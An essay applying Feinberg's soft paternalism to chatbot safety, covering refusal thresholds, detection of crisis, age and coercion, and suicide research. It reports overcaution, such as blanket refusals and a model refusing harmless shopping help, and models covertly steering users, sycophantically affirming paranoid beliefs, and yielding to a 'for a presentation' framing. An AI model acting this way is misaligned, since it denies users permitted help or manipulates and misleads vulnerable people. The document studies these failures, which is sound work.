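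Culver and Gert think it protects autonomy better to admit openly that doctors may occasionally overrule a competent refusal than to stretch the word "incompetent" to fit the cases. Den Hartogh goes further and would give up the distinction between hard and soft paternalism. He asks why someone who can tell the options apart and pick one should need any further ability, if all that matters is that people run their own lives. He also points out that interference classed as soft can still be painful, since a woman with dementia may be as indignant as anyone else when others forbid her to cook.

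But den Hartogh also sketches an answer that Feinberg could use. Suppose autonomy means shaping one's life by values one has held for some time. A decision that could end that life, or change it beyond recognition, may then require more ability than a minor one, because the person could lose more of what they have shaped. This would explain, without appealing to welfare, why choosing an amputation requires more ability than choosing a haircut. Den Hartogh doesn't fully commit to the idea, and he warns that onlookers who appeal to someone's lasting values can easily end up imposing their own.

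### The cost of each mistake

Another reply keeps the meaning of voluntariness fixed but requires more certainty that a choice is voluntary when the stakes are higher. In *Competence and Paternalism*, DeMarco (2002) rejects sliding scales, including Feinberg's. He uses two clinical cases involving amputation to argue for a fixed concept of competence, with clearer evidence required when the risk is greater. Of the publications that Berens and Kim reviewed, 22 supported a variable threshold and 12 supported only this evidential view. The evidential view resembles Feinberg's rule about evidence for his tribunal, except that the required certainty rises with the harm rather than with the rarity of the choice.

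There are two possible mistakes. One is to stop a voluntary choice, and the other is to permit a nonvoluntary one. Let *p* be the probability that the choice is voluntary enough, *S* the cost of wrongly stopping it and *H* the cost of wrongly permitting it. The expected cost of stopping the person is *p* × *S*, and the expected cost of letting them go ahead is (1 − *p*) × *H*. Letting them go ahead is the better bet when

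*p* > *H* / (*H* + *S*)

The costs in this table are invented, but they show how the required confidence rises with the harm.

| Harm if the person goes ahead | Cost of stopping a voluntary choice | Cost of permitting a nonvoluntary one | Confidence needed to permit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratches and a cold | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| A broken arm | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| A lasting disability | 10 | 90 | 90% |
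| Death | 10 | 990 | 99% |

Welfare affects these figures, since *H* measures how badly the person would be hurt. But a soft paternalist counts that harm only if the choice was not voluntary enough. Suppose a choice will lead to death, and an official is 99.5 percent sure that it is voluntary enough. Letting the person go ahead has an expected loss of 0.005 × 990, or about 5, and stopping them has an expected loss of about 10, so the official should let them go ahead. A hard paternalist, who counts the harm even when the person chose it, would compare 990 with 10 and stop them. Greater certainty that the choice is voluntary reduces the weight a soft paternalist gives the harm, but not the weight a hard paternalist gives it.

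Weighing how bad each error would be also doesn't sacrifice sovereignty for welfare in the way Feinberg forbade. An official who can't be certain whether a person's choice is voluntary has to risk wronging that person, either by overriding a decision they made or by leaving them to suffer something they never decided on.

A hard paternalist could also abuse the formula to justify almost any refusal by giving little weight to other people's freedom. The table always gives wrongly stopping someone a weight of 10, but being kept from a decision central to one's life is surely worse than being kept from a haircut. If the weight in the last row were 110 instead of 10, the confidence needed would fall from 99 to 90 percent.

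The evidential reply also applies when everyone knows that the man considering the amputation is mildly depressed, because they may not know whether he would make the same choice if he were well. That doubt is tolerable before a haircut but much less so before an operation he can't undo. A doctor who requires a higher degree of voluntariness and one who requires more evidence of it will often ask him the same questions.

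The two views differ when the patient's ability is known for certain. If the feverish woman's ability is exactly 5, and 5 is the fixed standard, DeMarco's view lets her refuse the antibiotic. A doctor using the sliding scale would still overrule her, because the risk of death raises the required ability above 5. Feinberg's rule would also overrule her, and Buchanan and Brock's charge is hardest to answer in this case. Feinberg would have to rely on something like den Hartogh's broader idea of autonomy, or accept a fixed standard and require stricter evidence when the harm is greater. The second option is safer for a soft paternalist, because only the required certainty rises with the harm.

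### A standard that nobody could meet

In practice, a variable standard becomes hard paternalism when no evidence the person could give would satisfy it. One can test this by asking whoever applies the standard, before they hear the person, what evidence would change their mind. If the answer is "nothing," they are prepared to stop people whose choices are voluntary.

Feinberg came close to this test by making his presumption rebuttable. He also thought it circular to infer illness from a choice and then use that illness to show that the choice is nonvoluntary. Someone who reasons like this will accept only a change of mind as proof of sanity. Officials need some sign of illness other than the choice itself, and a person can help dispel the suspicion by giving a reason, even a bad one, that makes the choice easier to understand.

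A demanding standard of voluntariness can still be soft paternalist. Den Hartogh imagines a healthy, happy man who wants to die at 42 because Elvis Presley died at that age. A panel may reasonably find this reason unbelievable and ask whether he has others. The panel becomes hard paternalist only if it would also reject every further answer he could give.

The formula gives the same result, because *H* / (*H* + *S*) stays below 100 percent for any finite harm, as long as stopping the person has some downside. So someone who demands complete certainty can't defend the demand merely by pointing to how bad a mistake would be.

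### A chatbot that always refuses

Suppose a company has its chatbot refuse to plan any solo winter crossing. The rule appears to fail the test because nothing the swimmer writes can change the answer, but the company may be refusing everyone because, like the maker of a childproof cap, it can't tell whose choice is voluntary enough. To check whether this is the reason, one can ask if the company would let the chatbot help a swimmer whom an experienced coach had met and could vouch for. If it would still refuse, it has adopted a standard nobody could meet.

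The best defense of a fixed refusal comes from Feinberg's discussion of slavery contracts. He imagined a benevolent person who agrees to become a slave in exchange for millions of dollars for medical research. He thought this choice could be voluntary, but that the presumption against it is strong, the loss is total and permanent, and even an expensive test of voluntariness might often be wrong. The state might therefore be justified in presuming that no such agreement is voluntary, as "the least risky course." He proposed that it is better to wrongly deny a hundred people permission to become slaves than to wrongly permit one, which by the formula above means being at least 99 percent sure that the choice is voluntary before permitting it.

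A state that won't enforce a slavery contract is also like a chatbot that refuses a request. It declines to provide a service, but it doesn't punish anyone for living as another person's servant.

Whether the defense works for a particular request depends on how strong the evidence would have to be. The odds that a choice is voluntary after one hears the evidence are

odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the choice is voluntary

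Suppose that only 20 of every 1,000 people who make a certain request do so voluntarily enough, so the odds start at 1 to 49. To be 99 percent sure, the company needs odds of 99 to 1. The evidence must be 49 × 99, or 4,851, times more likely to come from someone choosing voluntarily than from someone who isn't. A long investigation might conceivably produce evidence that strong, but a typed assurance of being calm and sane would not come close. A company could therefore apply a fair standard and still have to refuse everyone who asks.

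The standard is easier to meet for solo winter swimmers. In the earlier example, 980 of every 1,000 were choosing voluntarily, so the odds start at 49 to 1. Even if the company requires 99 percent confidence that a swimmer is choosing voluntarily, it needs evidence only about twice as likely to come from a voluntary chooser as from a mistaken one. A sensible answer to one question about the turning-back time might be enough, so the company can't defend refusing these swimmers by saying that the standard is out of reach.

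Feinberg admitted that a conclusive presumption would unfairly restrain some rational people. In other cases he suggested special hearings for people whom a general rule fits badly, such as a mystic who values drug-induced trances more than a healthy liver. A company that can't offer hearings can at least have its chatbot explain that it refuses this request from everyone, so that the person doesn't take the refusal as a judgment about their sanity. The company should also review the rule whenever better ways of checking voluntariness appear.

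## What a model can learn about whether a choice is voluntary

How well a chatbot can check whether a choice is voluntary depends on what might make it involuntary. One question may be enough to find out whether a swimmer knows what cold water does to the arms. But if someone is standing behind the swimmer and dictating the messages, the chatbot will probably never detect it.

### Six defeaters, seen through text

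Ignorance is the easiest defeater to detect, because people's answers tend to reveal what they know. An open question, such as how the swimmer will know when to get out, is more useful than asking whether they understand the risks. Someone who answers "when my fingers stop closing" has understood something that someone who answers "when I feel cold" may not have. Doctors test patients' understanding similarly before accepting a refusal of treatment. A user could look up a good answer and paste it in, but reading it would partly cure their ignorance. Pretending to be sober doesn't make a person less drunk. Even a good answer doesn't show that the user believes it, which was Dr. Doe's difficulty with Roe.

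Coercion is much harder to detect. The person under pressure often has good reason to hide it, and whoever is applying the pressure may be reading the screen. Doctors who treat hunger strikers talk to them alone for this reason, but a chatbot can't make sure the user is alone. Signs of coercion sometimes appear anyway, as when a user writes that "he" will be angry if they don't go through with something, or suddenly wants what they argued against last week. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, included messages about abuse when they tested software for spotting mental-health crises. In one, the writer feels they are always "walking on eggshells" around a man who scares them.

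Bad typing is not a reliable sign of intoxication, because sober people type badly too. To imitate ordinary texting, Nelson and colleagues put mistakes in spelling, grammar or punctuation into 57 percent of their crisis messages and 55 percent of the others. Speech may reveal more. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) describes an attempt to judge drivers' alcohol impairment from short recordings of their voices. The dataset was small, and the researchers warn that alcohol may affect different people's speech differently. They compared results with and without an adjustment for how each driver normally sounds. A chatbot with a voice mode could make the same adjustment only if its maker kept a sober recording of every user.

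Mental disorder often affects what people write, but the signs are ambiguous. Hopelessness, racing ideas or talk of secret messages may come from severe depression, mania or psychosis, or from grief, excitement or a novel the user is writing. Even a diagnosis does not show that a choice is involuntary, since many people with depression make sound decisions about their own lives. A disorder makes a choice involuntary only if it distorts that choice.

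Immaturity is hard to measure, so companies and lawmakers generally use age instead. A chatbot can ask for a date of birth, though a child can give a false one, or its maker can estimate age from how someone uses the service.

Timing can help a model judge whether a choice is hasty. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have a record of the swimmer planning the crossing since October, while one without memory can only ask. Returning a week later with the same plan is better evidence than any statement, because the user can't fake the delay and many impulses don't last that long. But persistence rules out only haste, since people can hold a delusion for months. The time of day is a weaker clue. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, found that such language was most frequent between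 midnight and six in the morning. But people are also awake at those hours for ordinary reasons, such as a nurse working a night shift or a swimmer who wants to start at dawn.

### What the evidence costs

A company could draw on at least eight kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it may show | How easily a user can fake it | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement, such as "I'm calm and sober" | Little by itself | In seconds | Low |
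| Answers to open questions | Whether the user understands the risk | With some research | Low |
| The same plan in several sessions | That the choice isn't a whim | Only by planning ahead | The company must keep past conversations |
| Time and pace of messages | Haste or lack of sleep | By waiting | Low for one chat, higher for months of records |
| Distress in the user's language | Depression or a crisis | By leaving it out | Software must examine everything the user writes |
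| Predicted age | Immaturity | By using an adult's account | Software must study the user's habits |
| Documents | Age, qualifications or a doctor's opinion | With a forgery, if nobody checks | High |
| Confirmation by someone else | Experience, sobriety or pressure | With a friend's help | High, because another person learns of the plan |

The evidence that is hardest to fake usually intrudes most on privacy, and it may still not show whether the choice is voluntary. A coach can confirm that the swimmer has crossed the lake before, but not that they are sober tonight. A psychiatrist's letter from March is weak evidence of someone's state of mind on a bad night in November. The person vouching for the swimmer may also be the one pressuring them, since a controlling partner would happily say that the swimmer is acting freely.

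Checking can also reduce later evidence. If people learn that software examines their messages for symptoms, some will stop mentioning how they feel. Those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to stop, so the company could know less about the users it most wants to protect.

### How often crisis detectors are right

Researchers have tested detection software more for suicidal risk than for most other defeaters. They usually report sensitivity, the share of real cases that a detector flags, and specificity, the share of other cases that it leaves alone. Neither figure measures how often a flag is right, because that also depends on how common real cases are.

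Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for the health company Verily, tested the company's crisis filter on 1,800 simulated messages, half of which described a crisis such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or abuse. The filter caught 99.0 percent of the crisis messages and wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of the others. A general moderation filter from OpenAI caught only 41.9 percent of the crisis messages but wrongly flagged just 0.1 percent of the others. NVIDIA's filter caught about 76 percent and wrongly flagged about 24 percent. If only 2 percent of messages came from people in crisis, about 72 percent of the messages Verily's filter flagged would be from people in crisis, compared with 90 percent for OpenAI's and 6 percent for NVIDIA's.

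These results probably overstate the Verily filter's accuracy, because 91 percent of the crisis messages stated the danger outright. On 794 messages written by people, its specificity fell to 85.9 percent while its sensitivity stayed at 98.2 percent. At those rates, if 2 percent of messages came from people in crisis, about one in eight flags would be correct. But human judgment is a weak standard of comparison, since Nelson and colleagues cite research in which clinicians detected crises only slightly better than chance.

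Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, used a language model to screen 600 randomly chosen real conversations from Ash, a mental-health chatbot, for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash. Clinicians who couldn't see the model's results found these in six conversations. The model flagged all six and five others, so its specificity was 99.2 percent and just over half its flags were right. With only six real cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54 percent.

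Users of a mental-health app also have a reason to describe their distress that someone asking about a lake lacks. Even on Ash, some users wrote about it indirectly. One invented a code of shapes and colors for self-harm and for how close they were to acting. The app's safety classifier missed the code when they later used it without explaining it. *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that general-purpose models can miss suicidal thinking expressed indirectly or as a request for knowledge. The question about near-freezing water is a request for knowledge.

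Bloom and colleagues studied language closer to everyday use. With permission, they collected and labeled 171,468 messages, searches and other entries that 22 teenagers at high risk had typed on their phones. Only 749 entries, or 0.44 percent, had to do with suicide. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, caught 86 percent of them. It wrongly flagged less than 2 percent of the other entries, but only 36 percent of its flags were correct. A word list adapted to teenagers' slang also caught 86 percent, and 57 percent of its flags were correct.

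The researchers then read all 8,247 entries that the word list had flagged in one group of participants. About half were about suicide. Of those, roughly 20 percent were jokes or exaggerations, and only 14.5 percent expressed the writer's own genuine, active and current suicidal thoughts. So about one flagged entry in thirteen showed the kind of danger that might justify stepping in. Newer models should be better at recognizing jokes, but genuine cases will still be rare.

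None of these tests measured voluntariness. Their labels were "crisis" or "suicide-related," and a person can think about death without losing the ability to make decisions. Feinberg would treat a correct flag as a reason to check whether the person's choice is voluntary.

### Depression, psychosis and a night without sleep

Detecting depression is harder than detecting an explicit threat of suicide. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 50 studies of speech or writing. The software was right in 80 percent of cases and identified 76 percent of the people with depression. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy for people with depression and for people without it, was 71 percent in the studies that reported it, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A chatbot that refused risky requests from everyone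 such software flagged would miss about a quarter of depressed users and refuse many users who were not depressed.

Some disorders become visible only over time. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote thirty messages from an imaginary user who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and gradually becomes psychotic. In late 2025 they sent the messages, one for each day, to fifteen models. Four trained raters judged when each model began to treat the situation as a possible illness.

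Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized the user's illness on day 3, and two other Claude models of the same generation did by day 6. OpenAI's two GPT-5.1 models took until days 7 and 14. Six models took at least three weeks, and four never did. Recognizing the illness didn't always change the advice. Both GPT-5.1 models eventually settled on a clinical view of the user, but neither suggested taking a break from the chatbot.

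Recognizing possible psychosis earlier isn't necessarily better. Sterna and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5's response as premature because the model treated mild and unusual experiences as a medical matter and tried to end its involvement. Every model received the same script about a person who was becoming ill, so the study measures something like sensitivity but not specificity, and a model that suspected psychosis in everybody would have scored very well on speed.

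The script also gives little idea of how a model would handle mania. The sleepless user who wanted to fly to Iceland wrote one excited message after two bad nights, so a model had no month of gradual change to compare it with. It could ask how much the user normally sleeps, or whether friends have remarked on their mood. But mania can make people feel unusually well, so the user might sincerely answer that nothing was wrong even if they were manic.

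### Guessing a user's age

OpenAI estimates whether each ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. According to *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals include the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed. The system may override the date of birth the user gave. When OpenAI is unsure, it treats the user as a minor, a policy it announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). Since August 2026, it has automatically moved accounts that seem to belong to minors into a version with stronger safeguards (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*).

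Adults can challenge the result by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the image within seven days and gives OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age. This process is the closest thing a chatbot company has to Feinberg's tribunal, because OpenAI presumes that a user is immature and the user can overturn that presumption with evidence other than their own word. It works for age because governments document it, but no document shows that someone is sober, unhurried or free from pressure.

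OpenAI admits that ChatGPT's age-detection system is "not perfect," and it misclassifies both minors and adults. According to Sherwood News and The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had classified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the teen version and resented having to give up privacy to leave it.

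The error rate among accounts labeled as teenagers depends on how many users are adults. Suppose 1,000 accounts include 100 minors, and the system misclassifies 12 percent of the minors and 5 percent of the adults. It then labels 88 minors and 45 adults as teenagers, so about a third of the people it restricts are adults. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, OpenAI has called ID checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but considers the compromise worthwhile.

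Treating a user of uncertain age as a teenager is probably reasonable for some purposes, because an adult in the teen version can still get help with most things, while a child in the adult version may see material that harms them. But age is only a rough guide to maturity, since people's judgment doesn't suddenly improve when they turn eighteen. A correct age label also doesn't ensure that the safeguards work. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) reports that testers posing as teenagers discussed self-harm for up to an hour without triggering an alert to a parent.

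### Ten thousand people and one question

An invented example shows what a company could do with a fairly good detector. Suppose 10,000 people ask how long an adult can swim in near-freezing water, and 100 of them are in crisis. The detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. It flags 90 of the people in crisis, and 5 percent of the other 9,900, which is 495 people. The share of flags that are right is

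90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

The chatbot then asks everyone it has flagged what they are planning. Suppose 60 percent of those in crisis give a worrying reply, such as saying that the return trip doesn't matter, but only 6 percent of the others do. Before the reply, the odds that a flagged person was in crisis were 90 to 495. Because a worrying reply is ten times as likely from someone in crisis, it raises those odds to 900 to 495, a probability of about 65 percent.

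| Group | In crisis | Not in crisis | Share in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Flagged, with a worrying reply | 54 | about 30 | about 65% |
| Flagged, with a reassuring reply | 36 | about 465 | 7% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 0.1% |

If 15 percent of flags are correct, the response should be at most a minor inconvenience to someone who is well. The chatbot can ask its question, or mention a crisis line alongside the answer. If 65 percent are correct, it has a good case for withholding the survival time, saying openly why, and urging the person to talk to someone now. Calling the police would be much harder to justify on this evidence alone, because more than a third of the calls would be about people who were not in crisis.

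The formula for weighing the two kinds of mistake gives a similar result, but it depends on how much a refusal is assumed to protect people. The weights used earlier were 10 for wrongly stopping someone and 990 for a death, but one answer from a chatbot rarely decides whether a person lives. If withholding the answer would save one in a hundred of the people in crisis, wrongly answering has an average weight of about 10, and the company needs to be about 50 percent confident that a user is not in crisis before the chatbot answers. The company is 85 percent confident after the flag, so the chatbot should answer, but only 35 percent confident after a worrying reply, so the chatbot should then withhold the answer. If withholding would save one in ten, the required confidence rises to about 91 percent, and the chatbot should withhold the answer after the flag alone.

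The 65 percent figure also depends on the reply to the follow-up question giving the company new information. If the detector flagged someone for sounding hopeless, and their reply is worrying only because it sounds hopeless too, the two signs are partly the same evidence and the true figure is lower. A better question would be about something the detector couldn't have picked up, such as who is coming along or how the swimmer will get home.

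The two steps together identify only 54 of the 100 people in crisis. The detector misses 10, and another 36 give a reassuring reply, perhaps because they guess what the question is for. If the chatbot gives the answer to anyone who replies reassuringly, those 36 people will get it even though the detector correctly flagged them.

### When a chatbot finds nothing wrong

Among the 9,415 people the detector didn't flag, only about one in 940 is in crisis. That is reassuring only because this detector catches most real cases. If it caught 42 percent of them, as OpenAI's moderation filter did in Nelson and colleagues' test, and raised few false alarms, the absence of a flag would lower the chance of a crisis only from 1 percent to about 0.6 percent. A chatbot can see almost no evidence of coercion, so finding no sign of it barely changes the probability. Finding no sign of a crisis also doesn't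 show that the swimmer is sober, well informed or acting without pressure.

A chatbot that finds no defeater has therefore not proved that a choice is voluntary, but Feinberg required no proof for ordinary choices. Most people who ask about cold water are curious, writing something or going swimming, so the chatbot can answer them without first establishing that they are well. The lack of proof matters much more for a request that few calm people make, because the choice is then presumed not to be voluntary, and finding no defeater isn't enough to overcome that presumption.

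A user's explanation for a request stops being useful evidence once people know which explanation works. Stamatis and colleagues repeated a published test in which researchers sent models dangerous requests about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, then added the sentence "This is for a presentation." The added sentence usually raised the rate of harmful answers. For self-harm requests, the rate rose from 12.7 to 58.1 percent for Kimi K2, but fell from 29 to 23 percent for GPT-5.2. In a study of teen accounts by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, the rate rose to 82 percent when researchers disguised their requests, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026).

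Suppose a chatbot gives the full answer about cold water to anyone who writes "I'm an experienced winter swimmer." At first, 80 percent of real winter swimmers happen to write it and only 8 percent of people in crisis do, so the phrase is good evidence that the user is a swimmer. Then someone posts it on a forum, and soon 80 percent of people in crisis write it too. The phrase no longer distinguishes the two groups, but the chatbot still withholds the full answer from the 20 percent of real swimmers who don't write it, perhaps because they are brief, don't read forums, or have swum for only one winter and are too scrupulous to call themselves experienced.

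The company may respond by asking for more proof, such as a club membership or a photo of an ID. Honest users then give up their privacy, while anyone willing to lie looks for another phrase that works. Questions about the swim itself work better, since even someone who invents a turning-back time gets a safer plan. Varying the questions makes it harder to share scripted answers, but someone who already knows the sport can still make up plausible ones.

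### The chatbot as a defeater

The evidence so far concerns problems that existed before the chatbot became involved. But Feinberg's later list of things that make a choice less voluntary includes subtle manipulation, and a chatbot may manipulate the user. Someone who decides to cross the lake after a chatbot spends an hour telling them how ready they are has made a less voluntary choice than someone who decided alone. The same is true of someone who stays at home because the chatbot mentioned only the dangers.

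Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, looked for hidden pressure of this sort. They gave six models 220 questions with no agreed answer, on subjects ranging from public policy and moral dilemmas to software design. They first made each model pick a side. Then, in a new conversation, they presented it with a user who leaned one way and wanted help thinking the question through. The model criticized the user's position one-sidedly in 46 percent of replies when the user leaned against its choice, compared with 16 percent when the user agreed with it. In 85 percent of the replies that argued against the user, the model never disclosed that it favored a side.

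The models didn't have to argue this way. When the researchers asked for the best case for either side, all six gave it at nearly full strength. The models also varied a great deal. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view in 42 percent of its critical replies, while Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, never did. The study didn't measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind, and its questions weren't about physical danger. But a chatbot could discourage a swimmer in the same way, by arranging the facts to favor staying at home while appearing neutral. That would be hard paternalism if the swimmer's choice was voluntary enough, and it would be as hard to notice as an omitted detail.

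Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment," meaning exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models sort and summarize the conversations instead of reading them directly.

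About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, usually because the model enthusiastically agreed with what the user already believed, and much less often because it invented facts. Sometimes the model wrote "CONFIRMED" in reply to a user's theory that people were plotting against them. Harmful patterns were more common when users were vulnerable. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. At 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, that would be about 300,000 conversations daily.

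These are estimates of potential harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had actually adopted or acted on distorted beliefs, but this figure misses people who never came back to complain. The classifications are approximate. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

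Some users sent personal messages that the model had written for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." Feinberg described nonvoluntary choices in almost the same terms, as alien to the person. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. So a company can't treat a user's satisfaction as evidence that a choice was voluntary. Training a chatbot to win approval may even teach it to make users' choices less voluntary.

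What a chatbot should do is less obvious when a user is already vulnerable. Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Capitulation*, ran 900 sessions with three models. In each session, the user describes a terrible day, says that people treat them as past their prime at thirty, and then asks for something that might earn respect. Depending on the version, they ask for a designer bag, a famous partner, or weight loss, possibly with appetite suppressants and surgery. Lee recorded whether the reply explained that getting what they asked for wouldn't solve the problem, and whether it helped the user get it or endorsed it as a source of status.

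All three models usually gave the explanation, in 93 to 96 percent of sessions on average. But Claude 4.6 never helped with the purchase, while GPT 5.4 did in 91 percent of sessions and Grok 4.1 in 99 percent. Lee calls a reply "adaptive capitulation" if it sympathizes with the user about an unfair world, says that the purchase won't fix it, and then uses that sympathy to lead into detailed help with the purchase. GPT's responses varied even when the user's messages were identical. In a hundred sessions about the bag, it both discouraged the user and helped in 60, only discouraged the user in 26, and only helped in 14.

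Feinberg would probably not count all of this help as a failure. A handbag isn't dangerous, so he would have no grounds for withholding advice about one from a sad adult. Claude's refusals therefore look less defensible than helping. A frank friend might explain that a bag won't bring respect and then suggest one. The drugs and surgery are different, because they carry physical risks and the user is asking on a very bad day. Claude told the user to see a doctor and not to rush the decision, which is close to a temporary intervention. Grok told the user that people look down on "excuses, not scales." That reply is worse than leaving the user's belief alone, because it strengthens the belief that is distorting the choice.

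Lee proposes that a reply include one small remark that leaves room for another explanation of the distress, without arguing against the user's goal. This would suit a soft paternalist because it may make the choice more voluntary without restricting it. But Lee hasn't tested the idea, and the study used three scripts rather than real people.

Of the factors that can make a choice less than voluntary, the chatbot's own influence is the easiest for a company to investigate, because the company can read the whole conversation and doesn't need a selfie, a doctor's letter or a phone call to a friend. If a swimmer says after forty messages that they will cross alone, the company can check whether the plan came from them or from the chatbot, and whether the chatbot praised their courage more often than it mentioned the cold. If it did, the chatbot should correct that imbalance before it asks the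 swimmer to prove anything.

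## Suicidal crisis

Feinberg wanted officials to presume that a wish for suicide is nonvoluntary "until shown otherwise," but his opposition to hard paternalism depends on his concession that "in some cases it can be shown otherwise."

*From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (2025), an essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, calls a similar idea the "Paternalistic Presumption" and describes it as common among doctors and psychiatrists. The essay gives three reasons to doubt that suicidal people are choosing freely. They may be acting on impulse, their suffering may overwhelm them, or depression may keep them from appreciating their reasons to live. Impulse is the easiest of these to study, because researchers can ask survivors how long they had thought about suicide before attempting it.

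### From the first thought to the attempt

*The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 82 patients within three days of a suicide attempt. Nearly half reported that ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt. In India, *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters* (Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues) found a median of 30 minutes, with a quarter of people taking five minutes or less. In Japan, *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time* (Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues, 2015) found that suicidal thoughts had begun that same day for 1,358 of 2,274 emergency patients, or 60 percent.

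Deisenhammer and colleagues found no link between how impulsive patients were and how quickly they had gone from thinking about suicide to attempting it, so a careful person can also decide to attempt suicide very quickly.

*Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients* (2026) reports interviews with 15 people who survived a suicide attempt. Twelve called the decision sudden. One recalled that "all the doubts went quiet—not resolved, just … silenced." Five described feeling numb or detached around the time of the attempt, and only two felt relief once they had decided. A choice made in a daze, with doubts unresolved, falls well short of voluntary on Feinberg's test, whatever the person's reasons.

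But all this evidence comes from people who survived. *Etiopathogenesis of Suicide* argues that those who die by suicide have usually thought about it for weeks, months or years, and that impulsive attempts are less often fatal. Deisenhammer and colleagues likewise found stronger intent to die in patients who had taken longer. Survivors may also underestimate how much they planned. For *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, researchers questioned people who had thought about suicide but never acted on it. Among those who denied ever having made a plan, 29 percent had taken some preparatory step.

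Haste therefore can't support the presumption in every case. In Kattimani and colleagues' study, people who had taken more than two hours were more likely than the rest to have a mood disorder and less likely to have been intoxicated. For them, the presumption has to rest mainly on illness or overwhelming distress. But illness shouldn't be taken for granted. *Socio-demographic characteristics, clinical profile and prevalence of existing mental illness*, a hospital study in Ethiopia, found that nearly a third of its 96 patients had acted within five minutes of deciding, but only three had a mental illness that the researchers could identify. The researchers may have missed some cases, but Feinberg would still object to inferring an illness from the attempt alone.

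### What happens to people who survive

Most people whom others stop from ending their lives seem not to die by suicide later, which suggests that suicidal people have generally not made a settled choice. Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) traced 515 people whom police officers had stopped at one well-known place in California, in some cases decades earlier, and 184 people who had made attempts elsewhere. According to Speaking of Suicide's *Where Are They Now?* (2013), 35 of the 515, about 7 percent, later died by suicide. Some suicides go unrecorded, so Seiden concludes slightly more cautiously that about 90 percent had not died by suicide or violence.

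Other follow-up studies had similar results, though the danger lasts for a long time. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* followed 98 people for 37 years after an attempt in 1963. Thirteen died by suicide, eight of them at least 15 years after the attempt. *Attempters' Longterm Survival*, a summary from Harvard's Means Matter, reports that 5 to 11 percent of people treated in hospital after an attempt eventually die by suicide. It also cites a study in which one in 25 people who came to a hospital after harming themselves died by suicide within five years. The general public's rate is about one in 10,000 a year, or one in 2,000 over five years, so their risk was roughly 80 times as high.

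Survival doesn't prove that the original choice was nonvoluntary. People also change their minds about voluntary decisions, and some of Seiden's 515 may have lived on because they got treatment or because the cause of their despair ended. Others may have gone on wishing to die without acting on it.

The follow-ups are better evidence about how much harm a mistake would do. Someone wrongly left alone may lose decades of life, which is far worse than the hours of freedom lost by someone wrongly held back. Most of Seiden's 515 had years ahead of them. That is enough to justify a short intervention based on the presumption, even when a stranger can't tell whether it is true of the person in front of them. It would not justify a long one. Most of the suicides in the 37-year study came after 15 years or more, so preventing them by force would have meant supervising 98 people for much of their lives.

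### How chatbots respond

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) puts the number at more than 1.35 million people a week, if ChatGPT has 900 million users.

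OpenAI had just updated its GPT-5 model with the help of more than 170 clinicians. The new version's replies met the company's standard 91 percent of the time on over 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77 percent for the version released that August. Clinicians who compared the new version with the older GPT-4o counted 52 percent fewer undesirable answers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* shows a smaller gain, from 87 to 93 percent, on separate tests about self-harm intent.

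OpenAI chose the difficult conversations because they tend to provoke bad replies, so 9 percent is not the everyday failure rate. The standard for an acceptable reply is also unclear. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71 to 77 percent of their ratings, which suggests that a competent psychiatrist would disagree with some of the replies a company counts as passes or failures.

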